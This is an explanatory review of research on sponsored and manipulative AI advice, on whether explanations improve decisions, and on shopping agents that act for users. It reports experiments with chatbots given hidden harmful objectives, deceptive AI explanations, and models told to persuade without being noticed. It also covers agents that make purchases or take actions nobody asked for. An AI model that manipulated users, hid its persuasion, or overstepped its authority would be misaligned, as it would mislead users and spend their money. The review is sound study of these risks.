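Users can learn from a "Sponsored" label that someone has paid, but not which sentences in the answer are meant to sell. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface, DISARM, that combines a general warning with labels on specific wording. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice warns that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag appears under any reply that uses emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Users who open the reply see the relevant words highlighted, with the name of the tactic, an explanation of how it may be affecting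 them and the hidden aim it may serve.

The 488 participants each discussed a topic of their choice with a chatbot that had a harmful secret objective. If someone asked about managing money, for instance, the chatbot might nudge them towards risky decisions. Before and after the conversation, participants rated how true they thought a related statement was, from 0 to 100.

| | Without DISARM | With DISARM |
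|---|---|---|
| Shift in belief towards the chatbot's objective (points out of 100) | 15.3 | 3.3 |
| Trust in the chatbot's good intentions (1–7) | 5.02 | 3.51 |
| Advice seemed biased (1–7) | 4.30 | 5.55 |
| Intention to act on at least some of the advice (1–7) | 4.24 | 3.23 |

Besides changing trust, DISARM reduced the shift in beliefs by 78% and lowered people's stated intention to follow the advice. Its effect on decisions is unknown because participants didn't have to make any. The die-roll experiments are a reason for caution, because people in them trusted the advice less but followed it more.

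An explanation may be less effective if it arrives after the user has made up their mind. Participants who had talked to the chatbot without DISARM learned about its secret objective at the end. Their intention to follow the advice then fell from 4.24 to 3.63, but it was still higher than the 3.23 among people who had seen the tactics exposed during the conversation.

Most people did not become strongly critical of the chatbot after being warned. DISARM users showed no resistance in 40.5% of their messages. They challenged the chatbot's motives in only 4.6%, and were much more likely to dispute what it had said.

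The experiment may make DISARM look better than it would in use. The chatbot always had a harmful objective, so distrust was always the right response. An interface that made people reject all advice, good or bad, would have scored just as well. Smith and colleagues would have needed to include an honest chatbot to find out whether users could distinguish it from the harmful one.

The interface also took its tags from the chatbot's own plans. Before each reply, the chatbot wrote a plan that named any tactics to include. When Smith and colleagues had an LLM identify the tactics from the text alone, its labels barely agreed with those of two human readers, who agreed only moderately with each other. A shop could build something like DISARM for its own assistant if it were willing to expose its sales techniques. A browser extension made by a consumer group would have to work from the text of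 the replies.

The experiments differ too much to show that exposing tactics works and labels don't. One measured choices between harmless books, and the other measured beliefs after a conversation with a chatbot meant to do harm. "This chatbot could be manipulative" is also a far stronger warning than "Sponsored". But the results fit the idea that people need help seeing how advice is slanted, as well as a warning that it might be.

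### What carries over from people to software

The fear of offending the adviser is the mechanism least likely to apply to software, because a chatbot has no feelings to hurt and no desire for a reward like the $20 voucher. A shopper at home also already has the privacy that helped people resist in the die-roll experiments. The book experiment is consistent with this, since disclosure there produced no increase in compliance like the one from 53% to 81%. Some of the pressure might return if the software speaks for a person, for example by mentioning that a purchase supports a small family business.

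Moral licensing requires someone who would otherwise feel responsible, which for an AI assistant means the people who write its instructions. A company that has labelled its adverts may feel entitled to push them harder, though none of these experiments tests this. In the book experiment, the models' own tactics were nearly the same with and without labels, apart from an occasional boast about sponsorship.

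Strategic exaggeration could be worse with software than with people. A human adviser has to guess how much a listener will discount the advice, but an operator can measure it. Suppose a label cuts sponsored bookings from 61% to 55%. The operator then tries 20 versions of the assistant's instructions on different customers and keeps the one that produces the most sponsored bookings. If that version brings them back up to 61%, it has offset the label's effect on sales, even though customers still see the label. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it.

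Models can adjust their persuasion on request. When Salvi and colleagues told them to avoid notice, detection fell by almost half, and the models dropped much of the extra detail about the sponsored books. They also sold fewer sponsored books this way (40.7% against 61.2%). An operator that fears discovery might accept that loss, but one that has already disclosed its sponsors has less reason to be subtle. The coin-jar advisers had much the same incentive.

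People discount biased advice too little because of how they process a disclosure, so the same problem should arise in full when the adviser is an AI. A "Sponsored" label makes discounting especially hard because it doesn't show how much the sponsorship affected the recommendation. In the earlier example, a shop secretly added a commission bonus to a vacuum cleaner's score. A customer who read "Sponsored" would have reason to be suspicious but wouldn't know how much to discount the recommendation. "Without its commission bonus, this machine would have come last of three" would show them exactly what to correct.

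The remedies also don't all apply equally well to AI. A shopping agent could easily wait a day before paying. But if delay helped in the die-roll experiments by relieving social pressure, it may help less with a chatbot that exerts none, unless the user spends the day looking at other options.

A second adviser seems more promising. Human second opinions take time and money, but another model could review the same products within seconds and show its answer next to the first, which would meet the condition that both opinions arrive together. The other conditions are harder to meet. Users would have to believe that the second model had no sponsor, and the first model's advice would have to look clearly biased. In the book experiment, fewer than a quarter of people noticed any bias from the openly persuasive chatbot. The second model would also need access to the full catalogue.

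The company that runs a chatbot, not the chatbot itself, decides whether to accept commissions. In the dot experiment, the prospect of disclosure cut the share of advisers who accepted a conflict by about half. The advisers who declined were individuals who gave up a dollar or two, mostly for ethical reasons they stated themselves. The prospect of a disclosure label may have less effect on a company that would have to give up millions in advertising revenue.

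## Do explanations lead to better decisions?

An assistant with no sponsor can still be wrong, so its users have to decide when to believe it. A good explanation would reduce both over-reliance, which is following the assistant's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance, which is rejecting its advice when it is right.

### Better decisions from mere persuasion

Suppose someone needs a replacement filter for a vacuum cleaner, and only one of the filters on sale fits. An assistant picks the right one 80% of the time. Users pick it 60% of the time on their own, and their mistakes are unrelated to the assistant's. Users who reject the assistant's advice use their own choice.

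Without an explanation, users accept 70% of the advice whether or not it is right. The share who get the right filter is

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.74

A persuasive explanation raises acceptance to 90%, again regardless of merit. An informative explanation leads users to accept 90% of the right advice but only 40% of the wrong advice, which gives

0.8 × 0.9 + (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6) × 0.6 = 0.84

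| Explanation | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% | 74% |
| Persuasive | 90% | 90% | 78% |
| Informative | 90% | 40% | 84% |

The persuasive explanation increases correct decisions by four percentage points, but it also raises over-reliance from 70% to 90%. It improves decisions only because the assistant is better than the user, so following its advice more often helps on average. It could never raise correct decisions above 80%, the rate users would reach by always following the advice. If the assistant were right half the time, the same explanation would lower correct decisions from 53% to 51%, while the informative one would raise them to 66%.

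Better decisions with explanations aren't enough to show that the explanations inform people. Researchers also need to report how often people followed right and wrong advice, or show that people working with the assistant did better than either the people or the assistant alone, which they call complementary performance.

The example favors informative explanations because it assumes that users are as accurate when the assistant is wrong as they are overall. But the same questions are often hard for both people and machines, and rejecting a wrong answer helps only if the user can find a better one. If users were still right 60% of the time overall but only 30% of the time when the assistant was wrong, they would be right 81% of the time with the informative explanation, instead of 84%.

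Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to the usual definition of over-reliance because it depends on hindsight. Suppose an AI recommends approving two identical loan applications, and one borrower repays while the other defaults. Under the usual definition, a bank clerk who followed both recommendations relied on the AI correctly in one case and over-relied in the other, despite having no way to tell them apart. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether the clerk followed whichever of the two, clerk or AI, was more likely to be right, given what the clerk could know. This is a fairer way to judge a person, but over many decisions, comparing how often people accept correct and incorrect advice still shows whether an explanation helps them tell good advice from bad.

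### When the AI is no better than the user

In the early experiments that seemed to show that explanations improved decisions, the AI was usually much more accurate than the participants. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. People who had the AI's help reached 75%, so they would have been right more often if they had always accepted its answer.

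Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, removed this advantage by choosing questions on which the AI and people were about equally accurate. Their studies had 1,626 participants and three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the US law school admission test. All the participants who had AI help saw its answer and confidence level, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or phrases that supported the answer, and for the logic questions it was a short written argument.

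For the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw the AI's explanation of its answer reached 88%. On all three tasks, no type of explanation made people significantly more accurate than seeing only the AI's answer and confidence. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, much like the persuasive explanation in the filter example.

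Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, people who saw its explanation were about 5% more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. Most people working alone got those reviews right, so people using the AI may have found its mistakes easy to spot and become warier of it.

The researchers also tried an explanation that gave evidence for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't improve. Even so, on the logic questions, 63% of those who had this kind of explanation rated the AI useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its confidence.

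The arguments for the logic questions were justifications in the strict sense. One of the researchers condensed the arguments for the correct answers from a test preparation book and made up an argument for each wrong option in the same style, so readers could not tell the two kinds apart by tone.

### What the averages show

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Whether the AI explained itself made no significant difference to either result.

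It mattered far more who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
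| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, shoppers should be better at judging advice about their own needs than advice about how long a motor will last.

The same researchers now run an automated review, in which AI agents find and code new experiments on generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. This time, the gain over people alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation.

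That may not be a reversal, though it looks like one. When the AI makes better decisions than people do, a persuasive explanation also produces a gain over people alone, and the review does not report that explanations helped people beat the AI. Experiments with explanations may also have used different tasks or better models. Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory and didn't adjust them for the number of factors they tested.

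### Answers that users can check

Fok and Weld argue that explanations so often fail because they help with a decision only to the extent that they let the user verify the answer. For example, finding the way out of a large maze is slow, but checking a route someone has drawn is quick. A user who can check the route will accept it when it works and reject it when it runs through a wall.

Most explanations in the research don't let people check whether the AI is right. An AI that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend may list age and past convictions as the main factors. Even if the list perfectly matches the factors the AI used, it doesn't tell a judge whether the prediction is correct. No explanation could, because nobody knows yet what the defendant will do.

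Highlighting the evidence for an AI's answer can be enough to verify some answers but not others. If a user asks where Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough. If an AI calls a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the whole review, because the reviewer may call the film terrible at the end.

Fok and Weld list results from 29 tasks in earlier studies. In five tasks, including trivia questions and mazes, the explanations let people check the AI's answer, and people with AI outperformed both people alone and AI alone. In 21 tasks, the explanations did not allow checking, and people with AI never outperformed both. In the other three, people with AI outperformed both with or without explanations.

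This pattern may be neater than it should be, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed checking after the results were known, and how well an explanation allows checking is a matter of degree. The theory needed a test that varied how easy the checking was.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) asked participants to work out which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted, and the route crossed a wall when the AI was wrong. The first experiment had 340 participants and mazes of three sizes.

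On the small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to over-reliance. On the largest, a 50-by-50 grid, it reduced over-reliance, and people were also more accurate. Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute this to effort. People can solve the maze themselves, check the AI's route or simply accept its answer. The route saves little work on an easy maze, but on a hard one, checking it takes much less effort than solving the maze, so fewer people accept the answer blindly.

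Later experiments in the series fit this account. Over-reliance fell more when the route was easy to follow than when it was given as written directions such as "left, up, right". It also fell when participants were paid more for a correct answer.

So a checkable explanation isn't enough, since checking it also has to save the user a good deal of work. Checking was also unusually reliable in the mazes, because every wrong explanation contained a visible error. In other settings, a wrong recommendation often comes with sensible reasons. Fok and Weld point out that an AI may also be right for a bad reason, and a user who spots the bad reason may then reject the right answer.

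It is harder to check that an option is the best of several than to check that it works. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits and a user who must find the nearest one. They predict that showing the shortest route to the recommended exit would not help much, because the user can't see whether another exit is closer, but that showing the shortest route to each of the three would. Nobody had tested this, but the logic also applies to shopping. A customer can check that a vacuum cleaner costs $220 and weighs 2.4 kilograms, but they need to see the rejected alternatives to check that it is the lightest under $250.

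Fok and Weld also conclude, more controversially, that faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision. If the drawn route leads out of the maze, it doesn't matter how the AI found it. They accept that faithful explanations can help people learn what a system is good at over time. That exception covers most recommendations, because people return to the same shop or chatbot.

### Empty and deceptive reasons

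An explanation can sway people even when it gives them nothing to check. For example, "We chose this filter because our system found it to be the best match" only restates the recommendation. Fok and Weld cite research in which simply including explanations increased trust in an AI's recommendations, in one case regardless of the explanations' quality. People may treat an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent without examining what it says. If they do, better wording will raise trust without improving decisions.

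A harder test is to give people explanations for false conclusions. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked 1,192 people to rate 20 news headlines or trivia statements from "definitely false" to "definitely true". After each rating, an AI gave its verdict and participants could revise their answer. About half the verdicts were wrong. One group saw only the verdict, such as "This is false", and another also saw a reason that the language model GPT-3 had written.

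An AI's wrong verdicts on headlines changed people's beliefs more when they came with a reason, making false headlines more believable and true ones less so. Deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. Doing well on a test of reflective thinking did not necessarily protect people, and neither did trusting AI less.

Bad logic did weaken deceptive explanations. People found explanations less credible when the stated facts didn't support the verdict. Users can sometimes notice this without looking anything up. For example, if an assistant recommends a filter for an old machine because it is "washable and highly rated", both facts may be true, but neither shows that the filter fits the machine.

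The trivia results should be read with some caution. Danry and colleagues print an example that labels the statement "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that the box is painted bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are orange. If the experiment used the same labels, at least one "deceptive" explanation was accurate, and people had good reason to believe it. This mistake wouldn't affect the results for headlines.

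### Making people think first

If people pay little attention to what explanations say, a designer can try to make them think before they see an explanation. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and were asked to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the highest-carbohydrate ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

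Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others first had to click a button, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer. The table shows how often people identified the key ingredient.

| | No AI | Explanation straight away | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its explanation straight away did far worse than people who had no help. Making people think first closed about half of that gap. But overall accuracy was almost unchanged, so the drop in over-reliance must have come with some under-reliance, which made these participants slightly less accurate when the AI was right.

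No group saw the AI's suggestion without an explanation, so the experiment can't show how much of the 8% is due to the explanation rather than the suggestion. It does show that this sort of explanation is a weak safeguard against the AI's mistakes. The explanation listed the carbohydrate savings and flavour match of each replacement, which didn't help anyone who hadn't noticed that the AI had missed the rice.

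When the AI was wrong, people tended to do worst with the designs they liked and trusted most. A company that chose its design by customer satisfaction would therefore probably pick one that encourages over-reliance.

The benefits also depended on the user. Buçinca and colleagues measured how much participants enjoyed effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, making participants think first helped them find the key ingredient whether or not they enjoyed effortful thinking. But only those who enjoyed it became significantly better at the whole task, which included choosing a replacement, and they still got only 11% of these questions completely right.

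### Higher stakes and "I don't know"

People can also respond to doubtful advice by not deciding, as when a shopper who isn't sure that any filter fits leaves without buying one. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about, so the AI's answers were nearly always wrong.

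In the first experiment, participants declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% when they could consult it. In the second, the figures were 44% and 3%. The third experiment also measured confidence, which rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 with AI available, while the rate of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

The researchers then paid people ten cents for a right answer and deducted ten cents for a wrong one. In the third experiment, this made people consult the AI a little less and raised correct answers among those who had access to it from 10% to 17%. It had no significant effect on how often they declined to answer. In the next experiment, a reminder of the money appeared before every question, and people with AI declined 8% of the time instead of 2%. People without AI who saw the same reminder declined 41% of the time. The last experiment showed the AI's answer automatically,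 as search engines increasingly do, and the results were similar.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their participants can't have been delegating sensibly because the advice was so poor, but the participants didn't know it was poor. The researchers found that some leading models answer most of these questions correctly, so people who had used such models had some reason to defer. By Fok and Weld's standard, some of this deference may have been a reasonable strategy that failed because the experiment was designed to make it fail. The rise in confidence is harder to defend, because an answer about an obscure film detail gave people nothing to check.

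The experiments tested access to advice but did not vary its explanation. Together with the maze results, they suggest that small financial stakes make people more careful, but not careful enough. Larger stakes don't guarantee that explanations help. Fok and Weld's list includes a study of sepsis treatment in which the explanations did not let people check the AI's recommendations, and people working with the AI did not outperform both people alone and the AI alone.

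### Showing help only when it helps

Another option is to withhold help in cases where it tends to mislead. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, built a system that learns when to show people an AI's output. For each case, it estimates

value of showing = error rate without the output − error rate with it

and shows the output only if the value is positive and high enough to fit within a set budget.

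They applied this to records of earlier participants' decisions. When people sorted emails into genuine and fraudulent, always showing the AI's answer lowered accuracy from 79% to 76%. Showing it only for the roughly 30% of emails that the system selected raised accuracy to 81%. When people identified noisy images, always showing a short list of likely categories raised accuracy from 77% to 85%, and showing the list selectively added only about one more point.

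A simpler rule, which was to offer help on the cases that were hardest for an AI model to classify, worked badly for the emails. The AI's output can do more harm than good even when a case is difficult.

Two new experiments with 545 people compared letting the system decide when to help with letting people ask for help themselves. On images, people were right 80% of the time when the system decided and 77% when they did. On emails, they were right 82% and 83% of the time respectively, which is not a significant difference. People followed the AI's answers on emails less often when they hadn't asked for them (85% against 96%), which may have cancelled the benefit of the system choosing better when to help.

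The systems in these experiments gave an answer or a list of candidates, without reasons. The same method could decide when to show an explanation, but that would require first collecting decisions made with and without explanations. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, also account for the user's time. Advice can improve an expert's decision only by contradicting it, and experts such as radiologists spend time resolving the contradiction. In simulations, advisers that took this time into account and withheld unhelpful advice added more value than ordinary ones.

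### When no answer is right

Over-reliance means following advice that is wrong, but many choices, such as whether to take a promotion or buy a red sofa, have no right or wrong answer to check against. Studies of books and films can compare a person's estimate of an item with a later rating, but researchers can't see how someone's career would have gone if they had chosen differently. Recent studies have instead looked at which reasons people prefer and whether advice changes what they do.

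Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire and then showed them eight everyday dilemmas. Three AI advisers responded to each one. For someone who puts family before achievement and is considering a promotion, the replies might be:

- Keep the family time, because being present is how you care for your children.
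- Keep the family time, because it leaves you free for a bigger offer later.
- Take the promotion, because the extra money will help you care for your children.

The first adviser matches the person's values in both its decision and its reason, the second only in its decision, and the third only in its reason. When people chose which adviser to ask, they picked the third adviser most often, 40% of the time, which was about eight percentage points more than the first and ten more than the second.

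People may have wanted to hear a serious case for the option they were inclined to reject, which would be a good reason to consult an adviser. But the researchers inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire, so some participants may simply have agreed with the third adviser. A skilled salesperson could also appeal to the listener's own values to argue for the opposite choice. The experiment measured whom people wanted to hear from, so it can't show whether they would have made better decisions.

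The preference weakened when participants considered using the advisers for new tasks. They also became more cautious as an adviser gained control. They wanted none of the advisers in 12% of choices when they would consult one, and in 38% when it would act for them.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied a decision involving real money. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Before deciding, some discussed the choice with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another participant, and others had no discussion.

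People rated ChatGPT as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. ChatGPT wrote about eight times as much, gave reasons for its recommendations more often, and endorsed people's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. Yet the average donation was £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. A moderate effect remains possible, because the data are consistent with ChatGPT reducing donations by as much as £10 or increasing them by about £1 compared with no advice.

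Most people who received advice seem to have changed their plans little, since their initial plans accounted for roughly two-thirds of the variation in their final donations. The unchanged average alone doesn't show that the advice was useless, because good advice might lead a generous person with debts to give less and a financially comfortable person to give more, and the two changes would cancel out.

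Larger changes would not have shown that the advice was good, either. To find that out, someone would have to ask the donors months later whether they were glad they gave what they did. Maier and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Luettgau and others, which found that people readily followed personal advice from AI but that their well-being did not improve afterwards.

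## What should an agent show when it acts for someone?

If an agent buys a vacuum cleaner instead of just suggesting one, the user may see only a receipt. A bad choice costs the user money, and the explanation may come after the payment. KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* reports that some of the world's biggest banks are warning customers to be careful.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) sets out steps for such a purchase. The user delegates the task and leaves. The agent fills a cart intended to fit the request, the shop signs the checkout, and the agent pays with the permission it already has.

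Most people don't yet want an agent to buy things on its own. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) cites a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase alone. *Consumers want AI to help them shop* (Sandle, 2026) reports a similar reluctance in Europe.

The table follows one invented purchase and gives an example of what the agent could show at each point.

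| Point in the purchase | What the agent could show |
|---|---|
| Instruction | "Cordless, under $250 with delivery, as quiet as possible. I assumed you have hard floors." |
| Sources | "I searched four shops. A fifth blocks agents." |
| Shortlist | "The Finch (68 dB, $220) came first. The Robin is quieter (62 dB) but costs $255." |
| Payments | "The company behind the search tool earns a commission on the Finch." |
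| Approval | "Pay $220 for one Finch? You can return it within 30 days." |
| Record | The pages the agent opened, the cart and the receipt |

### Gaps in the instruction

People leave a lot out of their instructions, so the agent has to fill the gaps. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 employees of a large technology company use an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. Only two noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State.

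In a second study, 12 people checked an agent's finished tasks using different displays. They recognised 65% of the wrong answers when the display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and 39% when it was a flowchart of the agent's steps. Each display was used with different tasks, so one set may have been easier. Still, a user who sees an assumption like "you have hard floors" before the purchase can correct it in a few seconds instead of having to return the product later.

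### Platforms that pitch to the agent

Users can't easily tell where an agent didn't look. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reports that Amazon blocks outside agents. An agent may therefore call a product the "best option" without having checked anything sold there.

Hong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *The User Asks, Platforms Compete*, simulated a market in which an agent asks six platforms at once for a product. They built each request around a product that a real Amazon customer had bought and rated highly. Each platform offered one product from its own catalogue, with a pitch. The agent ranked the offers and showed a shortlist of three, and a simulated user bought one product or none.

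The highly rated product was among the offers nearly 90% of the time, compared with about 20% when the user entered a single platform at random. Most of that gain follows from the settings. Each product had one main seller, every other platform had a 10% chance of stocking it, and a platform that stocked it had at least an 80% chance of putting it forward. Those numbers alone give

one platform: 0.8 × (1 + 5 × 0.1) / 6 = 0.20

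all six platforms: 1 − 0.2 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.8)⁵ = 0.87

A shopper who already knows which shop has good vacuum cleaners would gain less.

With 24 platforms instead of six, the product was 8 percentage points more likely to be on offer but 13 points less likely to sell, because more rivals competed for the three places on the shortlist. Lengthening the shortlist from one place to six made the product 38 points more likely to appear on it but only 2 points more likely to sell.

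The pitches also affected the ranking. A third of the platforms stressed evidence and limitations, a third balanced benefits against drawbacks, and a third wrote confident pitches that emphasized the good points without inventing any. The confident platforms took 73–78% of first places. When the agent kept a record of whether each platform's past claims matched the buyer's later review, their share fell to 36–41%, and purchases of the highly rated product rose by 5.8 points.

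This is encouraging, but one LLM played every part, including the buyer who wrote the reviews. Each simulated user also made about 100 requests in each product category, which gave the agent plenty to learn from. Real shoppers buy far less often and would have to rely on other people's experience. More simply, the agent could mark which parts of its explanation came from a seller's pitch.

### Adverts that only the agent reads

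Agents reach many shops and search services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. An MCP server runs the tool and returns the results to the agent, and the server's operator can include paid items in those results. The model then selects what to include in its reply, so an advert that was clearly labelled in the results can reach the user without its label, as an ordinary suggestion.

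For *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) searched public MCP servers for such adverts in November 2026. They read the servers' tool descriptions, queried tools that only look things up, and had language models check the suspected adverts. Of 101,363 open server addresses, 579 (0.57%) showed evidence of advertising, and 226 returned adverts during the tests. The researchers treat this as a lower bound, partly because they couldn't test nearly 160,000 addresses that require a login. The count also doesn't measure how many people use each server.

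The table shows what information came with the adverts.

| Information the agent received | Share of 6,499 adverts |
|---|---|
| The advertiser's name | 30.0% |
| The commercial relationship | 28.7% |
| An explicit "Sponsored" label | 9.3% |
| Separation from unpaid results | 6.5% |
| The reason for choosing this advert | 5.5% |
| None of these | 42.2% |

Disclosure was a little more common than the 9.3% figure suggests. Many of the adverts were affiliate links, which earn the operator a commission on a product the tool might have listed anyway, so "Sponsored" doesn't quite describe them. A shopper would still want to know about the commission, but fewer than a third of the adverts mentioned a commercial relationship. About 65% of the links also hid their destination, mostly behind a redirect on the operator's own site.

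Repeating a query brought back almost the same adverts, but rewording it, for instance to ask where to buy something, replaced many of them. Each tool's disclosures stayed the same.

Pouryousef and colleagues propose that servers attach a standard note to each advert giving its label, advertiser, destination and reason for appearing. The user's app could then display the note whatever the model writes. They want this built into MCP because server operators had placed at least 54% of the distinct adverts themselves, so a rule for advertising networks would miss most of them. The scheme relies on server operators to declare their adverts honestly, although software could check the notes against the affiliate codes in the links. It also wouldn't cover payments to the agent's own operator, which would have to disclose them separately.

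The measurements cover only what the agent receives, so nobody knows how many of these labels reach users. Models in the flight-booking experiments often did not mention the sponsorship, but their instructions favoured the sponsor.

### When may an agent buy without asking?

An agent can find a product that suits the user perfectly and still not be justified in buying it without asking. Shimizu and colleagues examined this distinction in a study published in October 2026. They began with cases where everything favoured a purchase: the product matched the shopper's taste, the description resolved a known concern such as fit, the price was normal, the shop accepted returns and stock was plentiful. They then changed one factor at a time, for example by removing the information about fit.

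Fifteen people judged 270 of these cases, which covered clothes and hotel rooms. Four or five people judged each case, imagining themselves as the shopper and choosing between "don't buy", "confirm first" and "buy automatically". The researchers also gave similar cases to 16 AI models under five standing instructions, ranging from "buy only if certain, else ask" to "just buy the best match".

Even when everything favoured a purchase, 37 of the 63 judgements were against buying automatically. When information was missing or contradictory, the models almost never bought clothes under the most cautious instruction, but they refrained in only about 60% of cases under the most permissive one. The Gemini models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 refrained from buying nearly every time, while some smaller models hardly ever did. In 60% of the purchases made despite missing or conflicting evidence, the model had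 itself reported the problem.

The models also bought 89% of the products that were a poor match for the shopper's taste. But when the price was 20% above the shopper's stated limit, they bought in only 0.4% of cases. A shopper who wants to restrain an agent should probably start by setting a numeric limit, such as a maximum price.

The standard prompt pushed the models towards buying by telling them that the user didn't want interruptions and that stopping at a recommendation left the task unfinished. The human benchmark is also weak. The annotators came from the researchers' network, and two of them co-wrote the paper. They often disagreed, with agreement of about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

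Some of that disagreement reflects consistent personal differences. A simple statistical model that had seen 30 to 40 of one person's answers predicted whether that person would allow an automatic purchase in new cases with a median accuracy of 79%. It did better than choosing the best combination of AI model and standing instruction. Part of this accuracy requires no knowledge of the person. People allowed automatic purchases of clothes only a quarter of the time, so always asking would match roughly three-quarters of their answers, compared with 81–86% for the personal models. For the one annotator who judged every case, a model trained on clothes did no better than guessing on hotels, and vice versa.

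Shimizu and colleagues also tested a safeguard that needs no personal data. Before each purchase, a second, cheaper model checks whether the product information settles the shopper's worry. If it doesn't, the agent must ask the shopper to confirm. This stopped every purchase based on weak information. With the most permissive instruction, the agents asked for confirmation 181 times, compared with 657 if they had always asked. But the researchers wrote the product information so that it clearly either settled the worry or didn't, and real product pages are less clear-cut.

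### Do people read approval requests?

Many companies rely on asking the user for approval. Shopify, for example, now lets agents prepare a purchase for the buyer to approve, according to EconoTimes' *Shopify Adds Buyer-Approved Checkout for AI Shopping Agents*. Approval protects buyers only if they notice when something is wrong.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the user. A third group set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

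People who were asked to approve each action blocked 60% of the unrequested ones, compared with 54% in the group with the model and only 40% in the group with its own rules. The last group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them, and they usually said yes. When asked about the lounge pass, 61% of them approved it, compared with 32% of those asked about every action. Setting the rules may have made them feel that the system was already protecting them. The comparison isn't fully randomized, because Yan recruited extra people for this group later.

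Not every approval was a mistake. At least 84% of each group let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to. Some people may also have wanted a lounge. Even so, an agent that proposes extras when it asks for approval is like a shop that offers them at the till. People who had to approve everything had little time to read the requests, since they spent 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each.

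The content of a request can help the user judge it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied requests that look harmless on their own. In one, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file, but the request doesn't show that the file contains the raw invoices. Eighty volunteers each used one of four screens to judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

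| What the screen showed | Approved unsafe requests | Approved safe requests | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 s |
| Also the user's instruction and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 s |
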